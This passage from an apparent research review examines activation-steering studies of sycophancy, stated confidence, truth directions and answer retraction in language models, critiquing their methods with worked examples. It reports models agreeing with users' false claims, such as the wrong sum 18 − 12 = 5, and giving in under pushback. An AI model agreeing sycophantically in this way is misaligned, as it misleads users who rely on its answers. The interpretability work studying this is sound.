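It is better to compare activations on the same question, as Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) did in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They asked two models trivia questions, challenged the correct answers in four ways, such as "Are you sure?", and compared activations from just before a model gave in with those from just before it held firm. In a pilot, the resulting direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to compute it, but only 0.53 on held-out questions. With more data, the best held-out AUROCs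 were 0.58 and 0.55. The method could find a direction where one existed, since it detected whether the user had pushed back with an AUROC of 1.000.

These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent deference more clearly. Buchan's evidence is also limited because it comes from one author's experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model with weights compressed to four bits each. Buchan could not repeat the comparison in a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, because steering reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%.

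### Separate directions for separate kinds of agreement

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, got a more encouraging result by giving each of two kinds of agreement its own vector. They defined the kinds by comparing the model's answer with the user's claim and the correct answer.

| | Model's answer is correct | Model's answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
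| Model disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

If the user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model also answers 5, that is sycophantic agreement. If both answer 6, it is genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise, such as calling this simple sum a brilliant question, is a separate category that doesn't depend on whether either answer is correct. The two agreement labels describe the answers, not the reasons for them, so a model that always agreed with the user would still show "genuine" agreement whenever the user was right.

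To exclude mistakes due to ignorance, Vennemeyer and colleagues used only questions that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the best alternative and appear in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies. They ran this check without steering, so it doesn't show how the model would have answered a neutral question while the vector was active.

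Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise each had a direction, computed as the difference between the model's mean activations on examples of that behaviour and on all other examples. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means parallel and 0 perpendicular). By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both at every layer.

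The next table shows how much steering changed the target behaviour, followed by the largest change in either of the other two behaviours. The figures are in percentage points and are averaged over all layers, including those where steering had little effect.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement vector | Genuine agreement vector | Praise vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
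| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The side effects are small, but for the two kinds of agreement the experiment's design nearly guarantees this. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. A single vector for agreement in general would have given much the same results. Adding it would raise agreement with false claims but could not raise agreement with true ones. Subtracting it would lower agreement with true claims but could hardly lower agreement with false ones.

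Their test on a sycophancy version of TruthfulQA avoids much of this problem. Without steering, 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's answers agreed with the user's misinformation, and 6.2% agreed with a true claim. Adding the sycophantic vector raised sycophantic agreement by 2.9 percentage points and genuine agreement by 0.1. Adding the genuine vector raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. Genuine agreement had room to rise, but the sycophantic vector barely raised it, which is evidence that the two vectors do different things. However, the effects are small, and they did not check whether the model knew the answers.

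The separation was less consistent in conversations where a user kept pressing a false assumption. The sycophantic vector made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine vector. But the two vectors had similar effects on the number of times the model changed its position, increasing it by 0.14 and 0.10.

### How both papers can be right

Buchan's vector pools all kinds of agreement, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues compute a vector for each kind. A small model with two features shows why this matters. Suppose that a late-layer activation contains one number for agreement (+1 if the model agrees with the user, −1 if not) and another for correctness (+1 if its answer is correct, −1 if not). The four cells of the grid then have these values:

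- genuine agreement: (1, 1)
- sycophantic agreement: (1, −1)
- correct disagreement: (−1, 1)
- incorrect disagreement: (−1, −1)

If the four cells are equally common, the three other than sycophantic agreement average (−1/3, 1/3). Subtracting this average from (1, −1) gives a sycophantic direction of (4/3, −4/3). The same calculation for genuine agreement gives (4/3, 4/3). These directions are perpendicular even though both contain the same agreement feature. If early layers contain only that feature, both directions there are (4/3, 0) and so parallel, which matches the change from 0.99 to 0.07.

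A pooled vector is the average activation for disagreement minus the average for agreement, or (−1, 0) − (1, 0) = (−2, 0). It opposes sycophantic and genuine agreement equally, even though the two are perfectly separable in the activations. Buchan also added the vector at layer 8 of 32. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly parallel in the early layers of a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, so a vector from that depth might not have distinguished the two even if they had been labeled separately.

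Under the two-feature model, steering could also be selective without a separate mechanism for each kind of agreement. Adding (4/3, −4/3) pushes the language model towards agreeing and towards being incorrect. Both pushes favour the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement may hardly change. Neither paper tested this account, but it shows that perpendicular directions do not rule out a shared tendency to agree.

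It also gives some reason to doubt the 2023 hope. Opinion questions have no correct answers, so a vector made from them would contain the agreement feature but not necessarily the correctness feature. The vector could still raise a TruthfulQA score by making the model less willing to agree with misconceptions.

However, reducing a model's agreement with the user does not have to reduce its factual accuracy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen 3 32B away from sycophancy, using either a vector built for that purpose or existing vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. On philosophical questions, the sycophancy vector lowered the average log-odds of siding with the user from 3.00 to 1.03, and the Skeptic and Judge vectors lowered them nearly as much. Random vectors of the same length as the sycophancy vector also lowered the log-odds by 1.10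 on average, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model's activations.

Kelkar and colleagues then gave the model eight true and eight false claims. Its replies contained the correct fact in all 16 cases, both without steering and with each of these three vectors. The test was small, and its single AI grader knew which vector had produced each reply. The grader also checked only for the correct fact, not whether the model said it agreed. A steered model could therefore answer NO to "The Earth is round" and still pass by explaining that the Earth is a sphere. The same NO would lower its score in Buchan's test.

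## Confidence without a change of mind

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. Its answer is Canberra, the most probable of the three. Researchers use "confidence" for both the probability of that answer and how sure the reply sounds. "It's Canberra" sounds surer than "I think it may be Canberra", though both give the same answer. Steering can change either kind of confidence without changing the answer.

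In the earlier formula, a larger a meant higher confidence. With several options, doubling a squares each probability and then rescales them to add up to 1. Canberra rises to 0.78, while Sydney falls to 0.20 and Melbourne to 0.02. As with true/false labels, sampled replies would become more accurate (78% instead of 60%) without any new knowledge. If steering also removed the words "I think", the model would sound surer but still hold the same answer.

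### Steering towards stated confidence

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied this kind of change in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They looked at the points where a model proposes an answer and then either stops or backtracks with a word like "Wait". Backtracking rarely produced a new answer. In 84% to 89% of responses from three 32-billion-parameter models, the model proposed only one distinct answer, though the average response contained about six to ten proposals.

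After each proposal, the researchers added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the model's average rating from the probabilities of the digits. Their vector was the difference in means between 100 highly rated proposals and 100 poorly rated ones. They did not use correctness labels, so the vector is a direction for stated confidence rather than truth.

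Subtracting the vector lowered the ratings by 3.3 to 5.2 points. Adding it raised them by only about 1 point, partly because many were already close to 9. Cheng and colleagues also added the vector at the end of a proposal, which lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 22 to 34 percentage points. Subtracting it there raised the probability by 36 to 42 points.

On a competition problem whose answer is 107, Olmo 3 32B without steering proposed 107 and then wrote "maybe the answer is smaller". With the vector added, it kept the same answer but worded it more confidently, as "I'll go with 107", and stopped reasoning.

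Wording alone had much less effect on backtracking than steering did. Where the models were about to backtrack, Cheng and colleagues replaced the proposal with a confident sentence containing the same answer. The probability of a backtracking word rose by about one percentage point in two models and fell by six in the third. Steering the original sentence lowered it by 48 to 71 percentage points. However, adding a confident sentence after the original made the models end their reasoning soon afterwards more often than steering did, so wording has some influence.

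### How confidence can affect the final answer

Backtracking sometimes corrects a mistake, so a more confident model might keep a wrong answer it would otherwise have dropped. To test this, Cheng and colleagues took wrong proposals on problems where the model had reached the right answer elsewhere. They generated four continuations from each proposal and steered every new token. They did the same for right proposals on problems the model had got wrong elsewhere. Each cell in the table gives the rates with steering away from confidence, without steering, and with steering towards confidence.

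| Model | Wrong proposal, right final answer | Right proposal, wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 18% / 16% / 11% | 9% / 7% / 4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 18% / 16% / 15% | 13% / 12% / 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 19% / 17% / 14% | 13% / 9% / 6% |

Across the three models, steering towards confidence cut recoveries from 121 to 97 out of 744 continuations, and steering away raised them to 136. These differences are small, and in Qwen steering towards confidence cut recoveries by only two out of 228 continuations. Continuations from the same proposal are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 744 independent ones.

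Still, the pattern fits an effect on confidence. A vector that pushed the model towards the truth should lead it to correct more wrong answers and abandon fewer right ones. In two of the models, the confidence vector reduced both kinds of change, making them more likely to keep whatever answer they had. In Qwen, it hardly affected either.

Some final answers did change, although the researchers had not built the vector to favour any particular answer. This is probably because steering changed how much the model checked its work before answering. So when steering changes a reasoning model's final answer, it may have changed only how readily the model stops checking.

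### Truth directions that barely change the answer

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) steered models with directions that did come from truth labels. They propose that models contain a range of truth directions, from those that work across all subjects to those that work in only one. They used statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, as well as examples of deception and sycophancy.

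An ordinary probe may mix domain-general and domain-specific directions, so Ying and colleagues separated them. They trained a probe on all the domains together, removed its direction from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this to get a series of perpendicular directions that worked across domains. After removing those, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of these directions classified statements well in their own domain and did little better than chance in others.

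They then steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with fourteen domain-specific directions and one general direction, adding each at every token in layer 15. For each of the 1,024 factual questions in the test set, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer. They drew the wrong answer at random from the other questions' answers of the same type, such as another person's name.

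On average, the domain-specific directions changed the difference between the two log-probabilities by +0.05, and the general direction changed it by −0.07. A change of +0.05 turns a preference of 3 to 1 for the correct answer into about 3.15 to 1. It could reverse a preference for the wrong answer only if the two answers were already almost equally probable.

The effects also grew with the model's initial preference for the correct answer. They were minimal in the tenth of questions where this preference was lowest and the model preferred the wrong answer. In the highest tenth, they averaged about +0.10 for the domain-specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the domain-specific directions reinforce correct knowledge the model already has and do not flip wrong answers to right ones.

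A change in *a* would produce this pattern. If *a* rises by 2%, a log-probability difference of 5 grows by 0.10 and a difference of 1 grows by 0.02. A vector that gave every correct answer the same extra support would have moved all the groups equally. But a rise in *a* should also strengthen the model's preference for the wrong answer on questions where it already favoured that answer. The experiment is a weak test of that prediction, because there were few such questions and the model's preferences on them may have been slight.

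Describing the result as greater confidence in known answers has two problems. First, Ying and colleagues found that the effective directions lowered the probability of the wrong answer and left that of the correct answer roughly unchanged. The correct answer became more probable relative to the wrong one, but the model did not become more likely to give it.

The second is that the model might never give the random wrong answer. In the Australian example, doubling a raises the ratio of Canberra to Melbourne from 6 to 36. The ratio would also be 36 if steering raised Sydney's probability to 0.63 and left Canberra at 0.36 and Melbourne at 0.01. The model's answer would then have changed to Sydney, but comparing Canberra with Melbourne would not detect the change. For the same reason, a preference for the correct answer over a random wrong one does not show that the model knew the correct answer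 in the first place.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction made things worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm. They also suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output.

These small effects don't show that truth directions in general can change only confidence. Ying and colleagues took their vectors from trained probes, which tend to steer less well than difference-in-means vectors, and they report results for only one steering strength. They also give no results for random directions, which would have helped to show how much of a 0.05 change is specific to the truth direction.

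### When the replies themselves change

*The Confidence Manifold* reports larger effects, in replies the models wrote themselves. The paper uses "confidence" to mean a model's internal representation of whether an answer is correct, not the answer's probability or tone. The two can differ on TruthfulQA, where models often repeat misconceptions with great certainty. In Qwen2-7B, the spread of next-token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.52, compared with 0.94 for a trained probe.

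The steering vector for Qwen2-7B was the direction of a probe trained on 200 TruthfulQA questions. The researchers added it at every token in layer 20 while the model answered the other 617. The 9.1-point effect mentioned earlier is the difference in error rate between the strongest push away from correctness (61%) and the strongest push towards it (52%). Without steering, the model got 56% of the questions wrong, so the strongest push towards correctness led it to get about 25 more questions right.

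The paper's abstract gives the effect as 9.1 points on six models, but only two of the six had an effect of that size, and the average was 6.8 points. The table shows the change in error rate, in percentage points, between the two extremes. For the correctness direction, a positive number means fewer errors when steering towards correctness.

| Model | Correctness direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
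|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The result for Gemma is not convincing. *The Confidence Manifold* subtracts the orthogonal direction's effect from the learned direction's effect and treats the difference, 2.8 − (−4.5) = 7.3 points, as the part specific to correctness. But the sign of an orthogonal direction is arbitrary, and reversing it would turn −4.5 into 4.5 and the difference into −1.7. Both control directions changed Gemma's error rate by more than the correctness direction did.

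For the other models, a change in *a* alone cannot explain the results. The models always wrote the most probable next token. Multiplying all the log-odds at the output by the same factor would not change which token was most probable, so the replies would have stayed the same. The correctness direction must therefore have changed which tokens were most probable.

That could mean a different answer or only different wording, and the scoring method does not reliably distinguish the two. The researchers counted a reply as correct if it shared more tokens with the reference list of correct answers than with the incorrect ones. Suppose an incorrect reference answer is "Carrots give you night vision" and a correct one is "Nothing special happens". The reply "Carrots do not give you night vision" would count as an error. If steering changed it to "Nothing special happens", it would count as correct,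 though the model rejected the myth both times.

This may be a serious problem in practice, because in a separate test on 300 questions, word-overlap scores for Qwen2-7B's replies agreed poorly with Qwen2-7B's own judgments of them. Of the three papers, this one has the best evidence that steering along a correctness direction changed some of the answers a model held, but it is unclear how much of the 9.1 points reflects such changes.

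### Measuring the answer, the probability and the wording

A better experiment would give the model a full list of plausible answers to each question, including the correct answer, the answer it gives without steering, and other common mistakes. Researchers would record the probability of every option at several steering strengths in both directions, and shuffle the option letters so that a preference for one letter cancels out. They would not need a judge to grade the replies, because the chosen letter is either right or wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* uses multiple-choice questions for this reason when it tests how well its method detects errors, but not when it tests steering.

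Questions that the model confidently gets wrong would be the most useful test. If steering only raises confidence, the wrong answer should become more probable and the order of the options should stay the same. If steering changes what the model believes, another option should overtake the wrong answer. Counting correct answers is not enough to distinguish these cases, especially if the researchers sample the replies.

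Researchers should measure the confidence of a reply's wording separately from its answer. One grader could extract the answer from each free-form reply and ignore any hedging. A second grader, with the answer hidden, could rate how sure the reply sounds. Neither should know whether the researchers had steered the model.

Tests of whether a model agrees with the user should also measure the model's confidence. Ying and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B was less likely to switch to a user's answer when it had given its original answer a higher probability. Steering that only raised confidence could therefore appear to reduce sycophancy.

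With reasoning models, researchers should also stop the reasoning right after the model proposes an answer and measure the probabilities of all the options. If steering doesn't change which option is most probable at that point but does change the final answer when the model continues, it probably works by changing how much the model checks its work.

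## Effects that a tendency to affirm does not predict

In most of the experiments so far, the vector could have favoured the measured answer directly. Two experiments are harder to explain that way. In one, researchers steered a premise and measured the effect on a separate conclusion. In the other, they steered a model's own answer and checked whether the model took it back, without asking the model whether anything was true.

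### From a steered premise to an unsteered conclusion

Schouten and colleagues studied whether steering one statement affects other statements that depend on it. They used school science questions, such as whether New York's shortest days come in December or June. Each prompt gives premises that bear on the question (New York is in the northern hemisphere, and December is in its winter), each followed by "is correct" or "is incorrect". The last line proposes an answer and labels it the same way. The premises entail "December" and contradict "June".

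They first looked for truth directions in the activations on the "correct" or "incorrect" label given to a proposed answer. One direction was the difference between the mean activations for rightly and wrongly labelled answers. If the right answer is December, then "December" labelled "correct" and "June" labelled "incorrect" are both rightly labelled, so the effect of the label word itself should roughly cancel.

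Next, they ran LLaMA-2-13B on prompts whose premises were all labelled "correct". In layers 8 to 14, they subtracted the direction from the activations on that label and on the full stop after it. They did not edit the activations on the tokens of the proposed answer. Finally, they applied a probe to those tokens to get a probability that the answer was true.

The probability of entailed answers fell and the probability of contradicted answers rose. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points for entailed answers. The direction found by difference in means had a larger effect than the one found by logistic regression, as it did when Marks and Tegmark flipped labels.

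The ten-point effect of steering towards falsity is less than half the effect of labelling the premises as false in the prompt. When Schouten and colleagues replaced "correct" with "incorrect" after the premises, the average probability of entailed answers fell from 0.85 to 0.59, and that of contradicted answers rose from 0.16 to 0.41 (using a difference-in-means probe at layer 15).

### What opposite signs rule out

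A uniform bias shifts the log-odds of every statement the same way, so it could not lower the log-odds of December and raise those of June. Attention could also carry a copy of the vector from the premises to the proposed answer, but if that copy is the same whichever answer the prompt proposes, it could not produce this pattern either. The observed pattern matches the prediction for a changed belief.

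However, the argument assumes that the published probability is a single reading of the probe, and it isn't. Schouten and colleagues present each proposed answer twice, once labelled "correct" and once "incorrect", and combine the two readings:

p = ½ [1 + p(labelled "correct") − p(labelled "incorrect")]

A large enough uniform shift in the probe's readings could move the combined probabilities for December and June in opposite directions. Suppose the log-odds for December are 1.7 when the label is "correct" and −1.7 when it is "incorrect", and the reverse for June. Lowering both of December's log-odds by 1.5 gives readings of 0.55 and 0.04, so its combined probability falls from 0.85 to about 0.76. The same shift raises June's from 0.15 to about 0.24. But the shift would have to be nearly as large as the original log-odds, since lowering them by 0.5 changes each combined probability by only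 about one percentage point. This explanation is therefore unlikely, and publishing the two readings separately would show whether it is correct.

### A rejected premise or a less reliable text

Both observed changes were towards 0.5. The model may have treated the premises as false, or the vector may have blurred the premises and so weakened their influence. These explanations are hard to tell apart because rejecting a supporting premise often only removes a reason for the conclusion. Someone who stops believing that New York is in the northern hemisphere has less reason to say December, but needs a further belief to conclude June.

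The opposite intervention, which steers premises labelled "incorrect" in the prompt towards truth, is more informative. A changed belief should move entailed answers further above 0.5, while blurring should move them closer to it. Schouten and colleagues also ran this version but discuss only the results for premises labelled "correct".

Their questions also allow another explanation, because the entailed answer is always correct and the contradicted one is always wrong. The model may already know, without using the premises, that New York's shortest days come in December. A vector that made the model rely less on its own knowledge would then make December a less likely answer and June a more likely one, even if the model inferred nothing from the hemisphere.

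There is some evidence that truth directions work this way. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose that models learn to represent truth because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, pairs of events that were both certainly false occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the text better by relying less on the facts it has memorized. The researchers trained small models on pairs of statements with the same truth value. These models first memorized the facts, then began to separate true statements from false ones and became less confident of the right answer after a false statement.

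Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when Llama-3-8B completed sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct language was about 4.5 times less probable when earlier sentences in the prompt were false than when they were true. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false sentences at every token in layer 11 tended to make the correct language more probable, even after false sentences.

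A preference for "true" or "yes" does not predict this effect, because the measured word was the name of a language. The vector seems to control how much the model relies on what it already knows, rather than give it a new belief about the person, since the same vector favoured the correct language for each person. This is closest to a change in *a*, the confidence coefficient in the earlier formula.

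Researchers could test this explanation of the premise experiment by steering an unrelated premise. If making a sentence about tree bark seem false also made December less likely and June more likely, the effect would not depend on the premise's content. Schouten and colleagues had unrelated premises in their data but steered only the relevant ones.

Irrelevant premises affected the probes considerably even without steering. With the same layer-15 probe, a premise of random letters changed the probability of the proposed answer 0.64 times as much as the real premise did, on average, and an unrelated sentence changed it 0.59 times as much. For some probes trained on prompts without premises, the ratio was above 1. These ratios ignore the direction of the change, so they can't explain the opposite signs, but they show that the probes respond to more than logical relations.

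Later work by Adarsh and colleagues is more encouraging on this point. They compared the truth vector for a statement with and without background text, and found that relevant text generally changed the vector more than random or irrelevant text. Text that conflicted with the model's stored knowledge also changed the vector's direction more than text that agreed with that knowledge. But their steering test counted how often the model's label for the claim itself switched, so it did not repeat the premise experiment.

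Another limitation is that Schouten and colleagues steered the premises along a direction and then measured the proposed answer along the same direction. They did not report whether steering changed the model's own choice between "correct" and "incorrect". The experiment is evidence that the model's internal assessment of the premises affects its assessment of the answer, as a belief should, but it does not show that the assessment of the answer affects what the model writes.

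### Taking back an answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured whether models take back wrong answers, without asking them a true/false question. For example, a user asks for a politician who was born in New York City, and the model's reply begins "Hillary Clinton". The model continues from that point, and may either end the reply or add that Clinton was born elsewhere and does not fit the request. Yang and Jia call the second response a retraction.

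One study included wrong answers only if the model had produced them itself and had contradicted them when asked separately, for example about the person's birthplace. Even so, Llama-3.1-8B retracted only 26% of its wrong answers about professions and birthplaces, and 15% when the question asked for the celebrity child of a named parent.

Yang and Jia built their steering vector from different questions. They took right and wrong answers to 2,400 trivia and science questions and calculated the difference in mean activations at the last token of the answer. A probe trained on the same data was poor at separating right from wrong answers in the retraction test, but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. They conclude that the direction represents what the model believes about its answer at that moment, which may differ from what it knows.

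They added or subtracted the vector only at the last token of the answer, such as the end of "Clinton". For Llama-3.1-8B, they steered each of layers 6 to 14 at a strength of 1.2, so the total change was much larger than one copy of the vector. They used ten wrong answers to find layers and strengths that caused retraction while keeping the text natural.

Subtracting the vector, which Yang and Jia call negative belief steering, led the models to retract over 70% of all answers. Adding it reduced the share of wrong answers retracted to 3% or less in every model and dataset. The next table gives retraction rates for wrong and correct answers separately, calculated from the paper's precision (the share of retractions that concerned wrong answers) and recall (the share of wrong answers retracted). Each cell gives the rate without steering, then with negative steering.

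| Model and question type | Wrong answers retracted | Correct answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, birthplaces | 26% / 93% | 3% / 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, celebrities | 15% / 77% | 4% / 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, birthplaces | 11% / 84% | 1% / 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, celebrities | 3% / 70% | 1% / 84% |
| OLMo 2 7B, birthplaces | 13% / 76% | 0% / 70% |
| OLMo 2 7B, celebrities | 2% / 74% | 1% / 77% |

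Steering made the models retract correct answers about as often as wrong ones. On the celebrity questions, all three models retracted a larger share of the correct answers. Retraction shifted in the same direction for both kinds of answer, whereas the effects in the premise experiment had opposite signs. Steering also did more than change how much evidence the models needed before retracting. For Llama-3.1-8B on birthplaces, sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.3 to 0.3, so retraction became a much poorer guide to which answers were wrong.

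### More than the next word

The vector might affect retraction just by keeping the model writing. Yang and Jia used a larger model to grade each reply, and told it to count information that conflicts with the request as a retraction. A model that named Clinton and then added her true birthplace could therefore count as retracting, even if steering had only stopped it from ending the reply.

Steering changed how often the models stopped right after answering. On birthplace questions, Llama-3.1-8B ended its reply or wrote a full stop right after 74% of its answers. Negative steering lowered this rate to 0.2%, and positive steering raised it to 99%. But stopping less often wouldn't explain why negative steering raised Qwen2.5-7B's retractions of wrong answers from 11% to 84%, since that model stopped after only 0.3% of its answers without steering. Writing more also wouldn't explain the retractions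 of correct answers, since stating the true birthplace would confirm them.

To test this more directly, Yang and Jia added "is" after the answer, so that the model had to continue from "Hillary Clinton is". Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B then retracted 57% of wrong answers on birthplace questions, up from 26%. Negative steering raised the rate to 97%, and positive steering lowered it to 32%. Without the added "is", positive steering had lowered it to less than 1%, so much of its effect there probably came from making the model stop early.

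In OLMo 2 7B, by contrast, steering at the original strength of 1.5 was not effective after an added "is", so Yang and Jia had to raise the strength to 5. They conclude that at the original strength, the vector acts mainly on the next token in this model. Even at 5, the model retracted only 14% of its wrong celebrity answers, compared with 1% without steering.

Yang and Jia also traced how the effect reaches later tokens. When a model processes a token, attention weights determine how much information it takes from each earlier position, and value vectors contain that information. Negative steering slightly increased the attention on the answer. To find out whether the weights or the value vectors mattered, they copied one or the other at the last answer token from a steered run into an unsteered one.

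In Llama-3.1-8B, with "is" added after the answer, copying the attention weights raised the retraction rate for wrong birthplace answers only from 57% to 59%. Copying the value vectors raised it to 98%, about as much as full steering did. On celebrity questions, copying the value vectors raised the rate from 14% to 56%, compared with 82% for full steering. Steering therefore seems to change the information that later tokens receive from the answer, which would not happen if it only made certain next words more likely. That information could still be a general signal to reject the answer.

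Stronger steering made a preference for words of rejection obvious. When Yang and Jia steered Llama-3.1-8B in layers 0 to 30, it consistently wrote "nor" right after the answer. When they doubled the steering strength for OLMo 2 7B, it frequently wrote "Nope" or "notwithstanding". They rejected these settings as unnatural, but the milder settings could produce a weaker form of the same preference, along with other effects.

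### Errors and uncertainty

A model might also retract an answer because it is unsure. Yang and Jia tested this with three measures of uncertainty for Llama-3.1-8B on birthplace questions. The spread of next-token probabilities during the answer predicted retraction with an AUROC of 0.518. The answer's rarity among five samples had an AUROC of 0.533, and the variety of those samples had one of 0.505. All three were close to chance, and the probe did much better.

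These measures describe how the model arrived at an answer, but it may assess the answer again after writing it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 3 27B in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. The model answered trivia questions and rated its confidence. In a later prompt, it read each answer and judged whether the answer was correct. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

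The probability of the answer's tokens did not predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Gemma's stated confidence predicted this with an AUROC of 0.74, and a probe on the line break right after the answer reached at least 0.89. The line break comes before the request to check the answer, so the model had computed something relevant to its verdict before being asked for one. When Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the activation at the line break recovered the model's ability to detect errors.

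This makes it more plausible that the direction in the retraction experiment reflects an assessment of the answer, since the researchers steered at nearly the same position. But stated confidence predicted the verdicts quite well, so retraction may still be related to some kind of confidence, even though the results for token probabilities were weak.

### A verdict on this answer or a general signal of error

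The vector may have changed whether the model judged "Hillary Clinton" to be a correct answer to this question. One reason to think so is that Yang and Jia built the vector from right and wrong answers to other questions, and none of its training examples involved retracting an answer. It also worked better than a second vector, which they built from actual retractions on birthplace questions. The second vector often made the model continue with phrases like "Hillary Clinton's friend", apparently because such phrases were common in those retractions. The first vector was less tied to particular wording.

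The other reading is that steering creates a general signal that something has gone wrong, and the model responds by correcting itself. This would explain why the models retracted correct and wrong answers about equally often. But this evidence is not decisive, because Yang and Jia steered each answer in a separate run. A vector that changed the model's verdict on whichever answer it was applied to would also make the model retract correct answers.

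A vector built without truth labels can have a similar effect. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) studies why models fail to correct errors in their own text that they would correct in a user's message. Its vector is the average activation for errors in the model's own text minus the average for errors in the user's message. Steering with it made models correct more of their own errors as the strength rose from 1 to 3, while a random vector generally left the rate near its starting level. Self-correction therefore does not require a truth direction, and an increase in retraction alone does not show that the model's assessment of the answer changed.

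Yang and Jia also tried their vector on arithmetic word problems. They took 188 solutions in which Llama-3.1-8B had reached the wrong final answer, and steered at the first mistake and the nine tokens before it. In one problem, a computer restarts partway through a download, which then has to begin again. Without steering, the model calculated the time for the remaining 60%. With negative steering, it began the same way but then wrote that the whole file had to be downloaded again.

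Negative steering led to the right final answer in 38% of these cases. The steering seems to have done more than make the model reject a step, because the model also had to find the right continuation. But positive steering, which should have made the model stand by its mistakes, also led to the right answer in 18% of cases. Disturbing the activations may be enough to correct some wrong solutions, so the 20-point difference is better evidence for the vector's specific effect than the full 38%.

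All 188 solutions were wrong to begin with, so the test could not show whether steering would also spoil right answers. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe clearly separated correct from incorrect reasoning, but steering with the error signal raised accuracy only from 53% to 56% at best in one model and from 60% to 61% in another. The paper concludes that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal. These results do not conflict with those of Yang and Jia, because the paper measured accuracy rather than retraction, and a model can easily become more willing to reject its answers without getting more of them right.

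Researchers could separate the two readings by having a model give two answers in one reply, such as "Hillary Clinton and Theodore Roosevelt", and steering only at the end of "Clinton". If steering changes the model's verdict on Clinton specifically, the model should still accept Roosevelt, who was born in New York City, as a valid answer. If steering acts as a general signal of error, the model should become more likely to reject both.

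### The missing question about the birthplace

None of these experiments involved asking the steered model where Clinton was born. Yang and Jia asked about birthplaces and professions only to build their dataset, in separate conversations without steering.

Steered models sometimes gave a birthplace without being asked. When the user asked for a poet born in Panama City, Llama-3.1-8B rejected its own answer, Giannina Braschi, and correctly added that she was born in San Juan, Puerto Rico. In that reply, the model still produced the fact that made its answer wrong. Both readings predict this. Steering could have made the model check the answer against its stored information about Braschi, or it could have made the model reject the answer and then explain the rejection with a true fact.

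Retractions of correct answers would be more informative. Suppose the model names Theodore Roosevelt as a politician born in New York City, and steering makes it retract the answer. If it is then asked in the same run where Roosevelt was born, it should name another city if steering has changed its belief about his birthplace, but still say New York City if steering has changed only its verdict on the answer. Llama-3.1-8B retracted about 520 correct answers of this kind under negative steering, but Yang and Jia did not report which birthplaces, if any, it gave for those politicians.

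## How an answer can flip while the stored facts stay the same

To label "The city of Chicago is in Canada", a model has to retrieve facts about Chicago, check the claim against them, and output the word that the prompt assigns to the result. Each step depends on the one before it. The steps overlap in a real network, but separating them helps explain how steering can change the label without changing the facts the model retrieved.

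### From fact to verdict to word

Let f be what the model has retrieved about Chicago, v its verdict on the statement, and w the log-odds that it answers TRUE. The verdict depends on f and the claim, and w depends on v and the prompt. If a researcher changes f from "United States" to "Canada", v and w change too, and so does every other answer that depends on f, such as the local currency. Changing v changes w but not f. Pushing the model towards the word TRUE at the colon can change w without changing f or v.

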